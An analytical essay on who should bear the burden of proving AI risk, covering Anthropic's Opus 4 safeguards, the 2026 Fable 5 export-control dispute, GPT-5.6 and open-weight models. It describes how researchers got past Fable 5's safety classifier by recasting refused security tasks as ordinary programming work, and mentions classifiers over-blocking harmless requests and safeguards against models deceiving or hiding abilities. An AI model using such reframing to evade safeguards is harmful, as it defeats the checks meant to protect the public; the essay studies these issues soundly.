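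But researchers can prove, to a stated level of confidence, that a model adds no more than a set amount of risk, for instance with a large enough non-inferiority trial. The EU rebuttal can require even less. If the leading models score 90% on a broad set of tests and a new one scores 40%, despite serious efforts to get its best performance, its provider has a good case.

The objection is more convincing when the claim is that safeguards will hold. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past them and all fail. The testers can then be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. But if the rate were 1% and 300 attackers each tried once, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attackers can also try methods that the testers never thought of.

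An authority with the burden of proof would face a similar difficulty, because it would have to prove that an attack which has not happened would happen with the model and would not happen without it. The objection is therefore a better argument against an unreachable standard than for moving the burden. If the cut-off is 2% and the best available tests can't bring a careful estimate below 5%, requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban. Legislators may want a ban, but they should know that they are choosing one.

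### When the authority must show danger

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the authority is that a needless restriction hurts the model's users, most of whom have no part in the proceedings. Officials may also restrict too much, because the public will blame them for an attack but may never notice the benefits it lost to a restriction. And a government that can restrict a product without proving anything can use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

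It is relatively easy for the authority to prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, because one working demonstration is enough, whereas a developer needs many failed attempts to suggest that it is not. But to show marginal risk, the authority also has to show that attackers couldn't do the same with other tools and that they would use this model.

A regulator can't do much of this without the developer's information. Under the US executive order of June 2026, developers decide whether to give officials access. The EU has stronger powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. A European Commission regulation describes how the Commission can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model and its source code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent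 its first formal requests three weeks after the powers took effect, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has otherwise relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

When the Commission considers a fine, the provider has to supply information. The Commission has to set out preliminary findings, and the provider can see the file and reply in writing, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page explains. This division deals with the information problem without making the company prove its innocence. It is less suitable for an open-weight release, because the harm may be irreversible by the time the authority has built its case.

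The Commission also has to act first if a model below the computing threshold is to be classified as having systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The burden then moves to the provider, who must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider can't use this route just to argue that the original designation was wrong. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria.

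A burden of proof means little if the authority that bears it also decides whether it has been met. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June 2026 order on these grounds. The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. One proposed response is to require the government to get a court order.

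### When a company binds itself

A company can also promise to act whenever it can't rule out a serious risk. This can be faster than either legal arrangement, because the company sees its own test results first and doesn't need to wait for an authority. Anthropic acted on such a promise in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use weapons such as biological ones.

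In the model's system card, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which aim to show that it has crossed one. Most of its tests were rule-out tests. If a model does too well on them, the company has shown only that it can't exclude the danger.

In the most relevant test, a small uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Another group also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and a third had a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

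| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger, though a developer could have used the same findings to justify releasing the model without extra safeguards.

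The size of the trial supports that judgement. If the ± figures show how much participants differed from one another, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and from 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Only the Opus 4 interval includes 2.8. If the figures are already margins of error, both intervals include it, and the trial alone could not have cleared either model. The trial also could not have reached the upper line, because with a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×.

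Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.8 at which Anthropic considered the stricter threshold reached, and 0.72 on the other, in the zone that called for more testing. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists found substantially higher risk in some steps in acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

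Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with the stricter protections, which included better security against theft and classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The classifiers required moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

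Those measures cost much less than withholding the model, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence of danger to justify them. Suppose such safeguards cost 0.1 in the earlier example, where a full restriction cost 1. If they prevented the harm, the regulator's cut-off would fall to 0.2% and the developer's to 1%. At an agreed probability of 5%, both would want the safeguards, even though they disagree about the value of a ban.

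This arrangement is weak because the company sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and judges the results. It can also change its commitments. A forum post from May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, pointed out that such policies were voluntary and that the US had no binding rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to follow their own policies, whatever thresholds they contain.

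Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it can't make a model safe enough. Under its current policy, Version 3.4, if Anthropic wants to go ahead because its marginal risk is small, it has to persuade only its own board and trust, not a regulator.

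## What happened in the dispute over Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic chose to add extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a danger in the model. A year later, the US government intervened three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and chose a much harsher measure.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, advertised Fable 5 as bringing "Mythos-level capabilities to all customers" with strong safeguards.

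As a safety margin, Anthropic had set the model's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that none of them had found a universal bypass.

The government knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company told officials the release date several times and they did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic goes further, saying the government explicitly approved the release. An administration official complains in the same article that Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. Both claims could be true, since Anthropic had said at the launch that no safeguards were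 perfect.

On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to report that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. He also expressed concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the White House asked (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Officials then consulted the NSA, which said it believed someone could remove the model's safeguards (WIRED, 2026, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*).

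An Anthropic source told Axios that officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official says in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick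 told him this was the goal.

News reports differ on whether the letter gave a reason. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, says he feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests how to reconcile the two accounts. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence but did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

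### The evidence

Amazon's paper was not public when TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest 'dangerous' US government ban on Anthropic's most powerful models* (2026) covered the dispute in June, and it does not appear to have been published since. The fullest account of it comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and got her copy from Anthropic. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

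According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to check the code for security problems. When the researchers presented the job as ordinary programming work, it cooperated, and they took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. Anthropic calls it a bypass, but says it reached only into the safety margin.

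Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. It reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and five of Anthropic's earlier models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that Fable 5's output was nothing special, but it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. Anthropic did not publish success rates or say how many attempts each model needed. Some of the flaws were already public, so models might have remembered those from their training data, though not the planted ones. Even Haiku 4.5 can do the task, so it doesn't separate strong models from weak ones.

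Amazon's paper could help check Anthropic's claim, because the researchers ran an Opus model on the same code. Moussouris doesn't report how the Opus model's results compared with Fable 5's.

On Sunday, 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media. The letter argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could do the same kind of code review. About 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google signed it.

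Moussouris also signed the letter, and she writes that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what the paper showed. It is better evidence that defenders were already using other models for this work and thought the ban was harmful, although many signatories presumably also wanted their own access back.

The choice of Moussouris as reviewer also caused trouble. Kahn (2026) recounts in *'Fix this code'* that an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement might have helped bring on the controls. Her politics don't affect whether her description is accurate. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

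Amazon had conflicting interests. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* notes that Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and its cloud host. Amazon therefore stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes it less likely that it exaggerated the finding to hurt Anthropic. But as a cloud company, it also has customers to protect from attacks, including governments, and good reason not to keep quiet about a risk. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials.

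| Evidence | Where it comes from | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's paper | Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and seller of Fable 5 | Moussouris's and Anthropic's descriptions |
| Comparison with other models | Anthropic | The results, without success rates |
| Open letter | Security professionals, many of them users of such models | The argument; most signatories had not seen the paper |
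| NSA's view that someone could strip away the safeguards | Press reports | Nothing |
| CAISI's tests of the safeguards | Anthropic and an unnamed official | Their short summaries |

CAISI is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which became involved in the talks that followed.

There is even less evidence for the claim in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim comes from one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. If the suspicion was correct, a comparison with GPT-5.5 would hardly have addressed it, but nobody has published any evidence for the suspicion.

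### Were the two sides judging the same thing?

Anthropic compared the outputs in Amazon's paper with what other models could produce, while officials compared the capabilities of Mythos with those of other models. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set.

Anthropic agrees with the officials about Mythos. It says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, which makes it "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". This contradicts the open letter written in Anthropic's defence. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos himself said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He added that Fable 5 could not search the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely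 used operating system, for security flaws on request, and that Amazon did not claim it could.

Both comparisons can be correct, and they fit into one formula. Let q be the chance that attackers break through Fable 5's safeguards to the full abilities of Mythos. Let M be the risk those abilities would add to what other models already allow, and F the risk that Fable 5 adds if its safeguards hold or fail only narrowly. Then

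marginal risk of Fable 5 = q × M + (1 − q) × F

Anthropic's tests suggest that F is close to zero, at least for tasks like Amazon's. The officials were worried about M, and Anthropic doesn't dispute that M is large. The disagreement was therefore about q, which tests of other models can't measure.

Amazon's finding does say something about q, but how much depends on what people expected beforehand. Suppose an official starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the safeguards are weak enough to fail completely. Weak safeguards would almost certainly show some narrow bypass within days, say 99% of the time. If strong ones would do so 90% of the time, Amazon's finding should raise the official's estimate only to about 11%. If strong ones would do so just 30% of the time, it should rise to about 27%:

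0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.27

With M at $100 million a year and F at zero, the marginal risk would rise from $10 million to $11 million in the first case and to $27 million in the second. Anthropic had said at the launch that every safeguard in the industry had narrow bypasses, which supports the first case. An official who had heard mainly that these were the strongest safeguards Anthropic had built might have held a view closer to the second.

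David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way around the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber capabilities.

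If that was true, q was close to 1 and the government had good reason to act quickly. But it doesn't match Moussouris's description of the paper, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The NSA or one of the other companies may have found something worse than Amazon did, or officials may have mistaken a narrow bypass for a universal one. Outsiders can't tell which without the NSA's analysis.

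The order also covered Mythos 5, which a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards can't explain. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic protected it mainly by choosing who could use it. The government was apparently also worried about who those users were, which would fit the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence.

### Had Anthropic taken the warning seriously?

Officials said that Anthropic's response mattered as much as the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

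This complaint has some bearing on risk, because attackers have more time to use a bypass if the company spends a week arguing than if it repairs the bypass within hours. A slow response is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of q.

But the two sides disagree about what happened. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details, only the demand to take Fable 5 down. The senior official who complained of "recklessness" also said the company had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. The Anthropic source denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. In Politico's account, Amodei asked for time and information without promising anything. Officials who wanted the model down in 90 minutes could easily have taken that as a refusal,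 which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Criticism of the process

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, accepted that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted but criticised how the administration had imposed these ones. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he says such decisions need a "transparent, risk-based process with clear rules and consistent standards". He pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether objective security concerns were driving the decision. The administration had already designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection.

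Warner wanted Congress to create a legal framework for testing and approving frontier models. Anthropic had asked for much the same on 12 June, when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee. He said that "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's dissemination (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The bureau had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such a letter does not require other departments' approval.

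The legal basis was uncertain too. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner. According to Harvard Law Review, it is a stretch to apply that to someone who sends a question to a model, because the user never sees the model's parameters or code. The government might reply that a foreign developer could send huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order partly on these grounds, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

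### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate and asked for more. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. His letter listed the approved organisations in an annex and also covered their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users.

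The more dangerous model returned before the one with stronger safeguards. That order makes sense if M is large and q is uncertain, because a short list of known users is then easier to approve than the whole public. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, so by then officials were no longer treating Anthropic as the only concern.

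Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the NSA, although other agencies were satisfied. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's paper in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks others. Someone who keeps trying may still get through, but Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect the repeated attempts. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily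 strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, in which CAISI rejected the first changes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong by industry standards but still too weak for this model.

The classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and sends them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says this happened, and that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos.

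In his letter of 30 June, as reported by DW, Lutnick based the decision on three commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane calls this a "conditional reprieve" and notes that the exact terms remain undisclosed.

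Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers. It also promised to share information about serious bypasses quickly, give the government computing power for testing and research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for bypasses, which would score how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools.

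### Did anyone settle the question of marginal risk?

Anthropic and the government negotiated without resolving whether Fable 5 had given attackers anything they couldn't get from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. The public accounts of the June letters mention safeguards, diversion risks and commitments, but no finding on that question. Anthropic never withdrew its claim that the model hadn't given attackers anything more, and the government never publicly accepted that claim.

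The new classifier shows that that comparison had little influence on the outcome. If Anthropic was right, attackers could get the same help from eight other models, so blocking it in Fable 5 protected nobody and made the model worse for programmers. The concession makes more sense as a way to reassure officials about q, by showing that Anthropic could repair a bypass and would when asked. It also hurt the company far less than staying offline would have. Anthropic could therefore accept it without agreeing that the bypass had been dangerous.

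Applied to the five points of disagreement, the case looks like this.

The choice of baseline was less of an obstacle than Anthropic's argument suggested, because both sides compared Anthropic's models with others on the market. Nobody proposed returning to search engines and textbooks as the baseline. But the government's threshold may cause problems later. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Mythos within months. Once they do, a new American model at that level would add much less risk but would still need clearance, unless the government changes the threshold.

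The talks may have brought the two sides closer on what the evidence showed, since government specialists and Anthropic's engineers examined the model together. The public learned little from this, because Amazon's paper and the NSA's analysis stayed private.

Nobody published an estimate of how the test results would translate into real attacks. Moussouris stressed that the researchers had needed several manual steps, which would stop some amateurs. Those steps would hardly stop a foreign intelligence agency, the kind of attacker at issue in the letter of 12 June. But such an agency also has experts and other models, so it has less need for the help that Amazon's researchers got.

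The negotiators worked most on how much credit to give safeguards, and by the end all the agencies involved were apparently satisfied. So was Amazon, whose warning had started the dispute. Its cloud security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had helped improve the protections, and that Fable 5 now gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities. She noted that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which is already public. Amazon was now making much the same argument about marginal risk as Anthropic.

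The dispute did not settle how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic had said that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model, but it had to fix one before Fable 5 could return. The government let the model back even though Anthropic still says that no model can be made proof against every bypass, so officials must be willing to accept some. They haven't said publicly how serious the next one would have to be for them to reimpose the controls. Moussouris thinks this pressures every American developer to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out next.

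## In which other cases did developers and authorities disagree?

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and because the model had not yet been released, nobody lost a model they were already using.

### GPT-5.6: a limit that OpenAI accepted

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model first to a small set of government-approved partners. They cited security concerns, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would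 be "approving access customer by customer".

The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

Most of the public evidence came from OpenAI. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

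OpenAI judged that Sol would help people find and fix flaws more than it would help them carry out whole attacks. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal bypasses of the safeguards. Officials published no assessment, so their view has to be inferred. During the Fable 5 dispute, one official had said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and the ExploitBench result put Sol close to that level.

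Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so comparing Sol with it doesn't show that Sol added little risk. If Sol's safeguards failed, its public release would have given everyone abilities that only those organisations had. Anthropic had defended Fable 5 by pointing to models that anyone could use, but OpenAI didn't make that argument about Sol in its statement.

OpenAI could have made that argument about Terra. GPT-5.5 was already on the market, and OpenAI said Terra performed about as well at half the price. If Terra was also about as good at hacking, the limit on it only kept attackers from getting the lower price. But a lower price can help attackers. If an attacker can afford ten attempts with GPT-5.5, and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65%. At half the price, the attacker can afford 20 attempts, and the chance rises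 to 88%.

OpenAI and the government disagreed over who should control access while testing continued. OpenAI accepted that some caution was necessary and justified a phased release on the grounds that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. But it objected to making government approval of access the long-term default, arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. It still accepted government approval as the quickest route to a broad release.

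Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own limit voluntary, unlike the order against Anthropic. That order had been in force for two weeks when the preview began, so OpenAI knew what the government might do if it refused. OpenAI's statement does not show how much this influenced the company.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI announced a public release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official denied any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), pointing out that the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. On this account there was no restriction to lift, so officials never had to explain what would have justified keeping the limit,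 which leaves the next developer with little guidance.

Later evidence gave each side some support. In December the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that Sol had failed every attempt to break into its hardest test network, even with safeguards off. This fits OpenAI's judgement that Sol was below Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, disclosed that Sol had refused only 59% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, might have stopped many of the rest, but the figure still suggests that officials had good reason to look closely at the safeguards.

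### Open-weight models: a baseline that nobody can lower

Officials could wait 13 days for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI controlled every copy. With an open-weight model, any waiting has to happen before publication.

The US government considered restricting open-weight models in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted the public about them. In its July report, the NTIA found that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time, but it did not rule out a need for them later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

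In this case the authority sided with the developers of open models, against researchers and others who feared that publication would help attackers. Both sides could accept that the evidence was thin, but they disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The NTIA chose not to restrict publication. That was reasonable if the models of 2024 added little risk, but nobody had established whether they did. Kapoor and colleagues had found most of the misuse studies they examined too incomplete to tell. Better evidence may also arrive too late. If developers publish 20 models while the government is monitoring and one turns out to be dangerous, a new rule can stop only later releases.

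The argument resumed in July 2026, this time over whether to limit Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI models run on, organised an open letter, and Anthropic took a separate position.

By then, open-weight models were closer to the best closed ones. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, they had trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. The institute later found narrower gaps on cyber tasks, even though the best models had improved quickly up to February 2026. It cautioned that these results did not show whether open models would also match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

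A small gap between the capabilities of open and closed models can support either side. Opponents of restrictions can argue that a new open model adds little risk because closed models could do the same things a few months earlier. Supporters can argue that those closed models had safeguards, while users will soon remove the open model's. Which argument is stronger depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work.

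The formula from the Fable 5 dispute shows how publishing an open-weight model changes the comparison. In that formula, q is the chance that attackers break through a closed model's safeguards, and M is the yearly risk its full abilities would add. Suppose q is 27%, M is $100 million, and the model adds no risk while its safeguards hold. Its marginal risk is $27 million a year. Then suppose another company publishes an open-weight model that gives attackers abilities accounting for $80 million of that $100 million.

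| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| What the closed model adds if its safeguards fail | $100 million | $20 million |
| Marginal risk of the closed model | $27 million | $5.4 million |
| Total added risk from both models | $27 million | $85.4 million |

The closed model's marginal risk has fallen by four fifths, although its developer has changed nothing. The strength of its safeguards also matters much less, because attackers can get most of the same help elsewhere. A regulator who takes the closed model offline now prevents $5.4 million of harm a year but cannot prevent the other $80 million. The same comparison lowers the marginal risk of every later model of similar ability.

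The closed model does much less to reduce the open model's marginal risk. The open model adds $58.4 million a year, the difference between the two totals, because the closed model's safeguards would probably have kept attackers out. A developer who justifies publishing a model by saying that a closed rival can already do the same things is therefore assuming that the rival's safeguards don't work.

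Publication also limits how long restricting a closed model is useful. If open models catch up after six months, even a permanent ban prevents at most six months of the closed model's marginal risk, or $13.5 million in this example. If they catch up after three months, the figure is about $6.8 million. A short delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix their systems.

Tse and colleagues would set lower capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones because releasing weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can monitor use and cut off abusers, which leaves some room for error. Once a model is published, attackers can remove its safeguards and share the altered copy, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues also point out that running and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power and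 expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

That barrier affects what a government could achieve by restricting a Chinese model. A US ban on using it would bind American companies, including those that run open models on their own computers for security work, but it would not stop a criminal abroad who already has a copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since a government can control chip sales much more easily than it can stop people copying a file. Restricting chip sales would do little, however, about a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

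### GPT-5.3-Codex: a complaint from a watchdog

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had also broken California law. There is no public sign that any authority took up the accusation.

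Both sides started from OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, one level below Critical. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI explained in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but it applied the associated cyber safeguards anyway.

The complaint was about a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. It said OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before the release. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if such a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently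 for long periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

The two sides therefore disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required, even before considering the evidence about the model. If the Midas Project was right about the wording, OpenAI broke the framework however little autonomy the model had, whereas on OpenAI's reading the answer depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy.

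OpenAI said its tests showed no long-range autonomy and that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule autonomy out, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It used this comparison with the developer's own previous model to argue for stronger safeguards.

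A made-up calculation shows how much depends on the proxy tests. Suppose the earlier model's record suggests a 60% chance that the new one has long-range autonomy. The tests miss autonomy 30% of the time when it is there, and never report it when it isn't. After a negative result, the chance that the model has it anyway is

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 31%

At 31%, a company can reasonably leave out safeguards if it needs convincing evidence of autonomy before adding them, but not if it has to rule autonomy out. OpenAI had taken the more cautious approach to cyber capability, where it acted without definitive evidence, but not to autonomy. The company might defend the difference by saying its tests gave it more reason to suspect cyber capability than autonomy. The difference would have been easier to defend if the framework had stated in advance how much evidence each judgement required.

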